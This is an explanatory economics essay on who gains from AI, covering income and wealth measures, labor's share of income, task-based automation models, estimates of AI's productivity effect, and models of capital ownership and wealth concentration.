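# Who gains from AI: how markets, government policy and social norms distribute the wealth that new technology creates

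## Income, wealth and the routes by which gains reach people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that once required human judgment, such as writing, programming, translating and reading medical scans. When software does such work faster or more cheaply, an economy can produce more from the same people and equipment. Economists call this a rise in productivity, which they usually measure as output per hour worked or, when they count machines and buildings as well as labor, as total factor productivity (TFP). Research on the distribution of gains from AI examines who receives the extra output.

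In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) said the internet raised living standards broadly but probably also widened inequality, because it did more for information-heavy jobs such as accounting than for construction work. He thought AI could go either way and declined to predict which.

### What to count

Income is the money and benefits a household receives over a year. Wealth, or net worth, is what the household owns on a given day minus what it owes. A surgeon fresh out of training can have a high income and negative wealth, while a retired couple in a paid-off house may have a low income and substantial wealth. Households turn income into wealth by saving, so a family that spends its whole paycheck builds no wealth this way. Wealth also produces income in the form of returns. A million dollars earning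 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years if all the returns are reinvested.

Wealth in the United States is distributed far more unevenly than income. The poorest fifth of households by income got 3 percent of all household income in 2025, according to Census data reported in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026). By Barr's figures, the bottom half of households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth.

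Labor income is payment for work, including benefits such as an employer's health insurance contributions. Capital income is payment for owning things: profit, interest and rent. The labor share is the percentage of an economy's income that is paid for work, and the capital share is the percentage that goes to owners. In the United States, employees' wages and benefits have fallen from 58 percent of national income in 1980 to about 51 percent, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). A plumber who owns the van and the business earns both labor and capital income, and statisticians have to split the total by some rule of thumb, which is one reason published labor shares differ.

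Market income is what a household receives before taxes and government transfers, and disposable income is what it has after them. In *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office, which does budget analysis for the US Congress, starts with labor, business and capital income, counting a gain on shares or property only once the owner sells. It adds social insurance benefits such as Social Security pensions, then adds benefits for people with low incomes and subtracts federal taxes. The result is close to disposable income, but it doesn't subtract state and local taxes. In 2022 the top 1 percent of households had 18 percent of income before low-income benefits and federal taxes, and 14 percent after them.

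The poorest households receive much of their support as health insurance rather than money. Public health insurance for low-income families was worth 48 percent of the lowest fifth's income before transfers and taxes in 2022, up from 9 percent in 1979. CBO's *Sensitivity of the Distribution of Household Income* (2026) explains that CBO counts this coverage as income because it affects a household's full economic resources. That is reasonable, but households can't pay rent with health insurance, so a rise in measured income at the bottom may not feel like one.

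An average (or mean) divides the total evenly among everyone, while the median is the income of the household in the middle. Suppose ten people each earn $50,000, and one is replaced by someone earning $5 million. The average rises to $545,000, but the median stays at $50,000. Economic growth per person is an average, so it can rise for years with little or no gain for the middle household. The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) gives a median US household income of $87,460 in 2025; Contreras puts the median after tax at $76,060.

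Median income can also rise while mean income falls, though this is less familiar. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median family income rose 7 percent after inflation between the 2022 and 2025 rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances, while mean income fell 6 percent. Each round asks about the previous year, so the comparison starts in 2021, when capital gains, most of which go to high-income households, reached a record in CBO's data. The drop from that peak probably explains much of the fall in the mean. Most families had modest gains, but looking only at the mean would suggest that American families were getting poorer.

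The Gini coefficient summarizes the spread of incomes in a single number, from 0, when everybody has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. According to the Conversable Economist blog's *Snapshots of the US Income Distribution* (2026), the coefficient is near 0.3 in the advanced economies of Europe and often between 0.4 and 0.5 in Latin American and sub-Saharan African countries.

### Four routes from a productivity gain to a household

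If a firm that prepares tax returns buys an AI system that halves the hours each return needs, the saving can go to some combination of workers through higher pay, customers through lower prices, owners through higher profits, and the government through tax revenue.

The firm may raise pay, perhaps because rival firms now bid for preparers who can each handle twice as many clients, or because the staff bargain for a share of the extra profit, which economists call rent-sharing. It might also find that it needs half as many preparers, in which case workers lose income. Automation tends to lower the labor share because the firm now pays a machine's owner for tasks it used to pay people to do.

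A firm that cuts its costs with AI may charge less. If every competitor can buy the same software, fees will fall toward the new, lower cost, and even clients who have never used AI will gain. This depends heavily on competition, both among the sellers of AI and among the firms that buy it. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) argue that if a handful of firms control AI with large effects on prices and wages, those firms will limit output to keep the price of AI up. That hurts consumers, but it gives some protection to the jobs and pay of workers whom AI would have replaced, because expensive AI replaces fewer of them.

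The firm may keep the saving as profit. Its owners then receive dividends, or the business becomes worth more, often well before the profits arrive, because investors pay for the earnings they expect. Only owners benefit, and the affluent are more heavily invested in stocks than other families, as Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) notes. As stocks rose from 2022 to 2025, the median net worth of the richest tenth of American families rose 31 percent, to $3.6 million, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). The median for all families rose 2 percent, to $215,900, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026), which draws on the same survey. Stock gains also reach families below the very rich, and rising retirement accounts were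 the main reason for the large increase in wealth among families headed by someone 75 or older.

Finally, the government taxes what the firm, its staff and its owners earn, and can pass the money on as benefits, services or tax cuts. A progressive tax system, which takes a larger percentage from higher incomes, collects more when income moves toward the top. Average federal tax rates are about 21 percent for all US households and 26 percent for the top fifth. On that basis, World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* reports a projection that federal debt would be lower by 49 percentage points of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year) after three decades if productivity grew faster, only the top fifth gained income from it, and policy stayed the same. Households would benefit from the lower debt only when the government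 spent more or taxed less than it otherwise would have.

Market competition for customers, workers and investment initially determines how much of a gain reaches people by each route. Government policy shapes that competition through antitrust, schooling and labor law, and moves money afterwards through taxes and spending. Social norms limit what employers feel able to pay, what customers will tolerate and which taxes voters will accept. Several routes can affect the same person. For example, a tax preparer who loses hours to tax software also files a return, pays taxes and may have a pension fund that owns shares in the company selling the software.

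### An economy that grows from 100 to 110

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to labor and 40 to capital. The top tenth of people get 30 percent of the labor income (18) and 80 percent of the capital income (32), for a total of 50. The other nine tenths get 42 from work and 8 from capital, also 50. The 80 percent is an assumption, and this economy is more unequal than the one in the Census figures, where the top fifth of households get 52.4 percent of income.

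Suppose AI raises output from 100 to 110, and the labor share falls from 60 to 54 percent. Total pay falls slightly, from 60 to 59.4, while capital income rises from 40 to 50.6. If each group keeps its old percentage of each kind of income, the income of the bottom nine tenths rises from 50 to 51.7 and that of the top tenth from 50 to 58.3.

Suppose the government then taxes half of the extra capital income of 10.6. The tax raises 5.3, of which the top tenth pay 4.24 and everyone else pays 1.06. The government returns the money in equal amounts per person, so the bottom nine tenths receive 4.77.

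| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with tax and equal payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Total pay | 60 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Capital income before tax | 40 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Income of the bottom nine tenths | 50 | 51.7 | 55.4 |
| Income of the top tenth | 50 | 58.3 | 54.6 |
| Gini coefficient (everyone within a group counted as equal) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Without the tax, average income rises 10 percent, and 83 percent of the gain goes to the top tenth of people. The bottom nine tenths as a group are still about 3 percent better off, but only because they own some capital. A worker who lives on wages alone, and whose pay moves with total wages, is 1 percent worse off.

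These figures already include the effect of lower prices because they measure quantities of goods. Suppose total money income stays fixed at 100 and the whole gain arrives as cheaper goods. Prices then fall by about 9 percent. Total pay falls from 60 to 54, a 10 percent cut, but it buys only 1 percent less than before. Workers would see the pay cut on the first payday, but they could more easily miss the lower prices.

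If output in the invented economy grows from 100 to 110, the labor share can fall to 54.5 percent (60 divided by 110) before total pay shrinks. The bottom nine tenths also receive capital income, so their total income holds steady until the labor share falls below about 50.9 percent. Both break-even shares fall as the economy grows. If output doubled to 200, labor could drop to a 30 percent share and still receive 60. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses this reasoning to argue that labor could get less than a quarter of GDP and the problem would still be manageable, because GDP would be so much larger. With output at 200, a 25 percent share gives 50 in pay, and a transfer of 10, or 5 percent of output, makes up the difference. The post adds that part of such a transfer could be a cut in payroll taxes, which are about 6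 percent of US GDP.

That argument is arithmetically sound, but it depends on the growth happening. An economy that gets 10 percent richer has far less room to make up for a smaller labor share than one that doubles. In a historical version of the argument, Axios sets the long fall in the US labor share beside a 39 percent rise in median household income, after inflation, between 1984 and 2024. On this view, workers took a smaller share of a much larger economy. But households can also raise their income by working more hours, so the 39 percent is not purely a gain in pay.

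Taxing half the extra capital income gives almost the same result as if the labor share had never fallen. Had that share stayed at 60 percent of 110, each group would have had exactly 55. Economists call the tax and payment redistribution because they change incomes after the market has set them. Predistribution keeps the labor share from falling, for example by strengthening unions, raising the minimum wage or improving schools.

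The example makes the tax look easier than it would be, because it assumes output stays at 110 however heavily the government taxes capital. In practice, owners can invest less or move their money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which models a capital tax paid out as an equal sum to everyone, warns that capital is far more mobile than labor and that many such taxes would need international cooperation. A tax office also can't observe "extra" capital income, because it would have to know what owners would have earned without AI, but a tax of about 10.5 percent on all capital income would raise the same 5.3 from the same people.

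Figures for whole groups also hide differences between individuals. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds, in a model where AI competes directly with some workers, that the total gains exceed those workers' losses, so taxes on the income from producing AI can pay for transfers that leave nobody worse off. But the money still has to reach the people who lost. In the invented economy, the equal payment more than covers a 1 percent pay cut, but it replaces only about a ninth of the lost wages for a typical worker in the bottom nine tenths who loses a job. Marginal Revolution also acknowledges that keeping total labor income whole is compatible with "enormous churn" among workers.

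### What fixes the division

The example assumed a labor share of 54 percent. It did not explain why the share fell to that level and not to 58 or 45, why the top tenth own so much of the capital, or why a government would pass the tax. The questions worth answering are what determines how a gain is divided and how anyone could find out.

No single method can show both who gains from AI and how the gains reach them. An economic model can derive labor's share of income from assumptions about how readily firms swap machines for people, but the result is only as reliable as those assumptions. The historical record shows what happened only once, while wars, schooling and unions were changing along with the machines, which makes the machines' effect hard to isolate. A workplace trial can isolate an AI tool's effect on employees' work by giving it to some of them at random, but it cannot measure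 the effect on prices across an economy or on the value of the employer's shares. National statistics cover everyone but mix the effects of AI with those of interest rates and trade. Surveys of fairness record opinions, which people may not act on when they vote or bargain.

Barr's speech cites two kinds of evidence that are easily confused. One is an experiment in which AI helped the weakest performers most, and the other is ownership data that point toward a wider gap between rich and poor. Both can be true, because the experiment measured the quality and speed of people's work and the ownership data measure who collects the returns. Sorting the research by whether it is hopeful or gloomy would make these findings look contradictory, so this section sorts it by kind of evidence and applies each kind to the part of the question it can address. Models come first because they describe the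 mechanisms that the other methods are used to detect.

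## Models of automation and wages

The invented economy above assumes, without explaining why, that labor's share of income fell from 60 to 54 percent. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, and Pascual Restrepo have built a family of models that explain what causes such a fall. Economists who disagree with Acemoglu about the size of AI's effects often use the same models.

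### Production as a range of tasks

In older textbook models, an economy produces output from capital and labor, and technical progress makes one or both of them more productive. Better machines usually raise wages in these models because each hour of work is done with more or better equipment. It is hard to use these models to describe a machine that does the worker's job.

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat work as a set of tasks. Sending out a hospital bill, for example, involves reading the patient's chart, finding the right codes, filling in a form and arguing with the insurer. In their model, firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Automation means machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before.

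In the simplest version, firms spend the same fraction of their costs on each task, however cheap that task becomes. (This amounts to an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If firms spent less on tasks that got cheaper, labor's share of income would hold up better.) So if people do 60 percent of the tasks, they get 60 percent of the income, and:

wage = people's share of tasks × output per worker

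Suppose output per worker is 100 and machines do 40 percent of the tasks, so the wage is 60. Machines then become able to do 46 percent. If output stayed at 100, the wage would drop to 54. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss the displacement effect. But firms only switch to machines that cost less, so output per worker rises, which raises the demand for people in the tasks they still do. This is the productivity effect. Because workers now receive 54 percent of output, the wage rises above 60 only if output per worker grows by more than 11.1 percent. Output in the invented economy grew by 10 percent, so total pay fell by 1 percent.

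As automation proceeds, each further step requires a larger rise in output to keep wages from falling. If machines go from doing 80 percent of tasks to 86 percent, people's share drops from 20 to 14 percent, and output has to rise by 43 percent to keep the wage where it was.

Creating new tasks for people has the opposite effect. If firms find enough new work for people to bring their share back up from 54 to 57 percent, output needs to rise only 5.3 percent. In an interview, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu cited podcasts as a new product that greatly expanded the demand for news. He thinks AI could help people do things they could not do before, but he doubts that companies are building it for that purpose. On the Me, Myself, and AI podcast episode *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), he warned that current incentives push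 AI toward centralization.

### Why slightly cheaper machines are the worst for workers

The productivity effect depends on how much firms save. Suppose a machine does a task for 97 percent of what a worker costs. The firm switches to the machine, the worker loses the whole task, and the economy saves only 3 percent of the task's cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such automation "so-so" technology. Self-checkout in supermarkets may be an example, since the store saves a cashier's wage but customers do the scanning.

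The table applies the simplest model to the move from 40 to 46 percent. The model assumes a fixed number of workers and wages that adjust until everyone has a job.

| Cost of machines on the newly automated tasks, compared with workers beforehand | Output, with the stock of capital fixed | Wage, with the stock of capital fixed | Wage, after investment has brought the return on capital back to its old level |
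|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent cheaper | +1.4% | −8.7% | +4.0% |
| 85 percent cheaper | +11.2% | about 0 | +23% |
| 95 percent cheaper | +18.8% | +6.9% | +40% |

With capital fixed, automating a task lowers wages unless the machine is about 85 percent cheaper than a person. A firm would gladly adopt software that cut the cost of a task by 30 percent, but in this model workers as a whole would lose almost as much as they would from software that saved nothing.

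Workers do much better in the last column. When firms want machines for more tasks, the return on capital rises, and investors build more machines. In the 30 percent case, the economy ends up with about a third more capital and 15.6 percent more output per worker. Labor's share is still only 54 percent, but the wage is higher than before. Whether automation raises or lowers wages can therefore depend on how quickly capital grows, and the model by itself doesn't specify how long the move from the middle column to the last would take.

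### When wages must rise

The last column illustrates an old result. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), a blog post, traces it to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon considered an economy that makes one good, which people can either eat or use as capital. Competition keeps the good's price equal to its cost:

wage × labor per unit + (1 + interest rate) × capital per unit = 1

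Suppose a unit of output sells for 1 and takes 0.56 hours of work and 0.4 units of capital to make. At an interest rate of 10 percent, capital costs 0.44 including interest, which leaves 0.56 for labor, so the hourly wage is 1. A new method needs only 0.4 hours but 0.5 units of capital. At the old wage it costs 0.95 per unit, so adopting it is profitable, and firms bid up wages until the profit is gone. If the interest rate stays at 10 percent, capital costs 0.55, labor gets 0.45, and the wage rises to 1.125. Workers then receive the whole gain, even though the method uses less labor. The wage falls below 1 only if the extra demand for capital pushes the interest rate above 20 percent. At 25 percent, it would be about 0.94.

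The argument works because labor is the only thing in fixed supply. Savers will provide more capital at the going interest rate, so the gain goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital.

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, proved a more general version, with any number of goods and types of worker. If doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are perfectly competitive and the interest rate is constant, any improvement in technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker. It must also raise the average wage as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper for decades.

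Caselli and Manning state that the average wage can rise while most workers lose, and that there may be no demand at all for some types of workers. Labor's share of income can also fall. Their theorem compares economies that have fully adjusted to different levels of technology, so it doesn't cover the years of adjustment, when displaced workers still have to pay their living expenses.

They also listed conditions under which the result would not hold. The gains might go to another scarce input, such as a rare mineral for robots, instead of to labor. Technology might let firms raise their markups, the gap between price and cost. The interest rate might rise, although Caselli and Manning saw no particular reason why it should. Ben Moll, an economist who has worked on automation with Restrepo, replied to the Digitopoly post that the result fails in his and his co-authors' work because they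 assume that savers supply more capital only at a higher return. According to the slides *The Labour Market Impact*, hosted by the Bank of England, workers in that case are harmed by too little investment, not too much. This fits the table above, where the losses occur while capital is scarce.

The AI boom has made some capital scarce. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that prices have climbed in industries that supply data centers directly, such as memory chips. These industries make a small share of all investment goods, and new chip factories could reverse the price increases. But if electricity or chips stayed scarce for decades, their owners could collect gains that would go to workers under the theorem.

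If robots equaled or surpassed people in every way, labor would no longer be scarce, because firms could manufacture it. Caselli and Manning found that once the economy had settled, wages would fall to zero, and that under perfect competition the prices of all goods would also fall to zero. They called this total abundance. They noted that an economy could not reach it instantly, but their method does not describe the transition.

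### Which workers gain and which lose

The average wage can rise while some workers' wages fall. For many years economists explained the widening pay gap mostly through skill-biased technical change, the idea that computers make educated workers more productive and so raise demand for them. If the number of graduates doesn't keep up with that demand, their pay rises relative to other workers' pay.

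Models in which technology makes graduates more productive can explain a wider pay gap, but they have trouble explaining why some people's pay fell. In the standard version, which has two groups of workers, higher graduate productivity also raises non-graduates' pay, because their colleagues are more productive. However, pay for American men without a degree fell by 10 to 20 percent after inflation between 1980 and 2017, while it rose for men with a degree, according to the Economics Observatory.

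The task model can produce such a fall in wages. If machines take over the tasks in which one group specializes, that group bears the displacement effect, while the productivity effect is spread over everyone. The wage losses of men without degrees are also hard to reconcile with Caselli and Manning's result that every type of worker gains if people can move freely between occupations. They thought free movement was a decent approximation for the long run, because employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed much less. Yet even over thirty-seven years, many men did not move to better-paid work. But trade and weaker unions could also have lowered their pay, so the fall alone does not prove that the task model is right.

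In a 2019 book chapter, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined AI that replaces workers. They identified two ways it makes incomes more unequal. Innovators may earn more than their innovation cost them, which is an economic rent. The technology also changes the prices of labor and other inputs, so wages fall for people who compete with machines, while owners of the inputs that machines need become richer. Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that a government able to redistribute money without cost could make everyone better off, but that without such transfers workers would not necessarily gain.

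Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik model the wages of three kinds of workers in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. AI can replace some, such as translators and routine coders. Others, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI and could also work elsewhere. The rest, such as nurses and managers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

While firms use both AI and replaceable workers for the same job, nobody will pay a replaceable worker more than AI costs for the same work. That worker's wage is therefore tied to the price of AI, which falls as AI improves. Builders are in the opposite position, because AI companies and ordinary firms compete to hire them. The wage of builders relative to replaceable workers is:

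(A × Φ)^(1/c)

Here A is the productivity of AI production, c is the builders' share of the cost of making AI, and Φ is a constant that depends on c. When builders do all the work of making AI, c and Φ both equal 1, and the ratio is A.

Suppose the three groups in that case are equal in size and each starts with a third of all income. If AI production becomes three times as productive as it was when firms first found AI worth using, Jackson and Kanik's formulas imply that output and the pay of nurses and managers both rise 10 percent. Builders' pay rises 65 percent and replaceable workers' pay falls 45 percent, so builders end up earning three times as much as replaceable workers.

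While firms are still switching to AI in Jackson and Kanik's model, the wage gap between engineers and translators doesn't depend on how many people are in each group. Translators who retrain as engineers get the higher wage, but the additional engineers make AI cheaper, which lowers pay for both groups and leaves the gap unchanged. In models of skill-biased technical change, by contrast, retraining also narrows the gap for workers who don't retrain.

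In Jackson and Kanik's model, if replaceable workers can also help to make AI, for example by testing it, their wages eventually stop falling and then grow with the economy. In a version where AI takes over that work too, the gap widens without limit.

Their model has no capital, so all income goes to workers. Real AI companies spend heavily on chips, buildings and electricity, and Jackson and Kanik acknowledged that the owners of such scarce inputs would receive part of the gain that goes to builders in the model. The 65 percent is therefore better read as the gain to everyone who supplies scarce inputs to AI, including some landlords and shareholders.

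### Monopoly AI and superstar firms

The results so far assume that AI companies compete until price equals cost. Jackson and Kanik found that a company with a monopoly on AI sells less and charges more. Replaceable workers' wages then fall by less, builders gain less, output is lower and the company keeps a profit. This agrees with Lehr and Restrepo's finding that powerful AI sellers slow the displacement of workers. But Jackson and Kanik calculated that a government willing to redistribute could make all workers better off under competition than under monopoly.

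Firms with market power that use technology pay workers less than competitive firms would. A competitive firm pays workers the value of what an extra hour of their work produces, and a firm that charges 20 percent above cost pays that value divided by 1.2. If technology makes workers 5 percent more productive but also helps firms raise their markups from 10 to 20 percent, real wages fall by nearly 4 percent. Caselli and Manning found that their result that someone must gain still holds when markups are steady, and that only rising markups threaten it.

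David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen proposed that the rise of "superstar" firms can also lower the labor share. A very productive company can sell a great deal without hiring in proportion, and often charges high markups, so it pays out a small part of its revenue as wages. As customers shift to such companies, the labor share of the whole industry falls. Suppose one firm pays out 40 percent of its income to workers and the others in its industry pay out 70 percent. If the first firm's part of the industry grows from 20 to 50 percent, the industry's labor share falls from 64 to 55 percent, even if no firm cuts its own labor share or automates anything.

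Autor and his co-authors found this pattern in US data. Labor's share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated, and most of the fall came from sales moving toward firms with low labor shares. The typical firm's labor share changed much less. A falling labor share is therefore weak evidence of automation without data on what happened inside firms. Acemoglu himself told Lichtenberg that people should spend less time debating capitalism and more time on the "enormous increase" in corporate power and monopoly.

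### Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect

In 2024 Acemoglu used the task model to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. He relied on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. By this theorem, when one part of the economy becomes more efficient, TFP for the whole economy rises by approximately the cost saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. If bakeries make up 1 percent of GDP and cut their costs by 10 percent, TFP rises by about 0.1 percent.

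Acemoglu took 20 percent as the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect. He assumed that using AI would pay off within ten years for 23 percent of these, or 4.6 percent of the total. For those tasks he put the saving in labor costs at 27 percent, and labor makes up 53.5 percent of the cost:

20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

That is the gain for the whole decade, or about 0.07 percent a year. He then lowered the ten-year estimate to less than 0.55 percent, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn and check, and he expected smaller savings on tasks where success depends on context.

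Other economists used the same method with different numbers. In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a gain about ten times as large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario for the years to 2030. The table draws on the comparison in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from MIT's Stone Center that lets readers enter their own numbers.

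| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | substantial | extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of those where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% in six years | 3.1% in six years | 13.4% in six years |

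(Korinek and colleagues work with logarithms of cost, so multiplying their columns gives slightly different totals.)

Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most three times Acemoglu's. But the formula multiplies four numbers, so moderate differences in each produce a tenfold difference in the result.

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) criticized how small the figure was. The post used an early version of the estimate, 0.71 percent over the decade, and its writer would have found 0.71 points plausible as an annual gain. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the channels by which Acemoglu thought AI could raise productivity. His calculation covered automation and AI that helps people with their existing tasks. It left out improvements to machines that already do a task, as well as new tasks, even though he considers new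 tasks the most valuable source of gains.

The inputs are also old. Acemoglu got the 27 percent by averaging the results of two 2023 studies, one of AI help with writing tasks and one of an AI tool for customer support. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, not language models. Those were sensible choices in early 2024, but later models are far more capable than the technology these studies tested.

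I think most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect, how soon firms will use it and how much they will save. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, so it might miss a transformation. In Jackson and Kanik's model, for instance, the gain from each further improvement in AI grows as firms spend more on it. But this limitation seems to matter less than the assumptions, since even for the extreme scenario the simple multiplication gives 14.4 percent and Korinek and colleagues' main model gives 13.4 percent.

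Acemoglu's view had changed little by 2026. *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports him saying in April that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years, contrary to the predictions of the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. In June he repeated to Lichtenberg his estimates that AI would affect about 5 percent of tasks, raise TFP by 0.55 percent and raise GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more. He said huge gains would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do). By October he was writing that current models are impressively capable, but that the AI labs may be producing "distorted intelligence" that malfunctions as people demand more of it. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*,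 replied that an AI could be both distorted and superintelligent.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but expect its economic effects to take time. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. Acemoglu's forecast is far lower, with AI adding little more than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found only small effects on US productivity so far. This result doesn't show which forecast is right, because most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and both forecasts allow for a slow start.

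Workers could lose even if the low estimate is right. A saving of 27 percent is close to the first row of the earlier table, where machines were 30 percent cheaper and wages fell while capital was fixed. If AI took over the affected tasks completely, Acemoglu's numbers would imply so-so automation, with little extra output to make up for the lost work, but if it mostly helped people with those tasks, they would keep the work and could gain. His 2024 paper also predicted that AI would widen the gap between capital and labor income.

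### What the models leave to measure

In these models, the same increase in automation can cut wages by 9 percent or raise them by 40 percent, depending on how much cheaper the machines are than workers and how far investment has adjusted. The observed wage combines the displacement effect and the productivity effect. To separate them, researchers need to know which tasks moved from workers to machines and how much firms saved, preferably for the same workers.

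Workplace trials can measure part of what a firm saves by using AI. They usually record how long a task takes, but the saving also depends on what the AI costs and who checks its mistakes. Trials are less useful for judging how many tasks firms will eventually hand over to AI, because the firms that volunteer may be the ones for which it works best.

The speed of adjustment matters just as much. If investors take five years to build the extra capital, most displaced workers will still be of working age when wages reach the higher levels in the last column of the table. If it takes 30 years, many of them will have retired. The speed at which workers change occupations matters too. In their most hopeful case, Caselli and Manning assume that workers can move freely between occupations. Employment records can show how many people move and what they earn afterwards.

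New tasks are the hardest to measure in advance because the jobs don't exist yet. Researchers can at least use the historical record to see how often earlier machines led to new work, and how long it took.

Who gains also depends on who owns the machines. Jackson and Kanik leave capital out, and the simplest task model includes only total capital income, without specifying who receives it. A displaced translator with a large pension fund could gain overall in an economy where one with no savings does not.

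## Models of capital ownership and wealth concentration

When capital's share of income rises, the people who own capital benefit, and in every country with good records a small group owns a large part of it. Whether the share keeps rising as owners save and reinvest depends largely on how easily capital can substitute for labor. Economists who think AI will make incomes far more unequal usually expect it to make this substitution much easier.

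### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily firms swap capital for labor when their relative price changes. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of using machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use 20 percent more, σ is 2.

The usual formula is CES, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", because it assumes that σ stays the same however much capital an economy has. With K for capital and L for labor, it implies:

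capital's share ÷ labor's share = constant × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital gets 40 percent of income and labor gets 60 percent, and capital per worker then quadruples. The effect on capital's share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If σ is 0.5, firms will use all the capital only if labor becomes 16 times as expensive relative to capital (4 to the power 1/σ). Owners have four times as much capital, but each unit earns a sixteenth of what it did relative to the wage, so the ratio of capital income to labor income falls to a quarter of its old value and capital's share drops to about 14 percent. If σ is 2, labor only has to become twice as expensive, so the ratio doubles and capital's share rises to about 57 percent. If σ is 1, labor becomes four times as expensive, which offsets the increase in capital, and the share stays at 40 percent.

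The table keeps technology and the number of workers fixed.

| | Output | Capital's share | Capital income | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Four times the capital, σ = 0.5 | 143 | 14% | 20 | 122 |
| Four times the capital, σ = 1 | 174 | 40% | 70 | 104 |
| Four times the capital, σ = 2 | 196 | 57% | 112 | 84 |

Total pay rises in all three cases because each worker has more equipment. Workers gain most when σ is low, and the owners' income then halves even though they own four times as much. Saving by the rich is self-correcting in that economy because each addition to their wealth lowers the return on the rest and raises wages.

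The formula leaves out automation, which changes the production process and can raise capital's share even if σ is below 1 and saving has not increased.

### Piketty's thesis

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth concentrates from generation to generation unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a large war destroys fortunes. Rich families save more of their income and earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. His best-known shorthand is "r − g", the return on wealth minus the economy's growth rate. If a fortune earns 5 percent a year, all of it reinvested, while the economy grows 2 percent a year, the fortune will be about four times as large relative to the economy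 after 50 years.

Concentrated ownership of an asset makes incomes unequal only if the asset produces a lot of income. Two firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, for example, with hardly any effect on inequality (Trammell and Patel 2025, *Capital in the 22nd Century*). Piketty's argument therefore also required capital's share of income to hold up or rise as the rich accumulated capital, which means an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) above 1. He believed σ had been that high for centuries.

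Most economists did not accept Piketty's view that capital can easily replace labor. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, think he will turn out to be right about the future, but they spend much of their essay on why he was wrong about the past. They cite research on firms and industries in which the return on capital falls quickly as capital accumulates, and a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found low substitutability to be a robust result for the United States. Among advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Steady growth is also hard to reconcile with high substitutability. If capital could easily have replaced labor, saving alone would have kept economies growing, and each improvement in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have not accelerated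 in that way.

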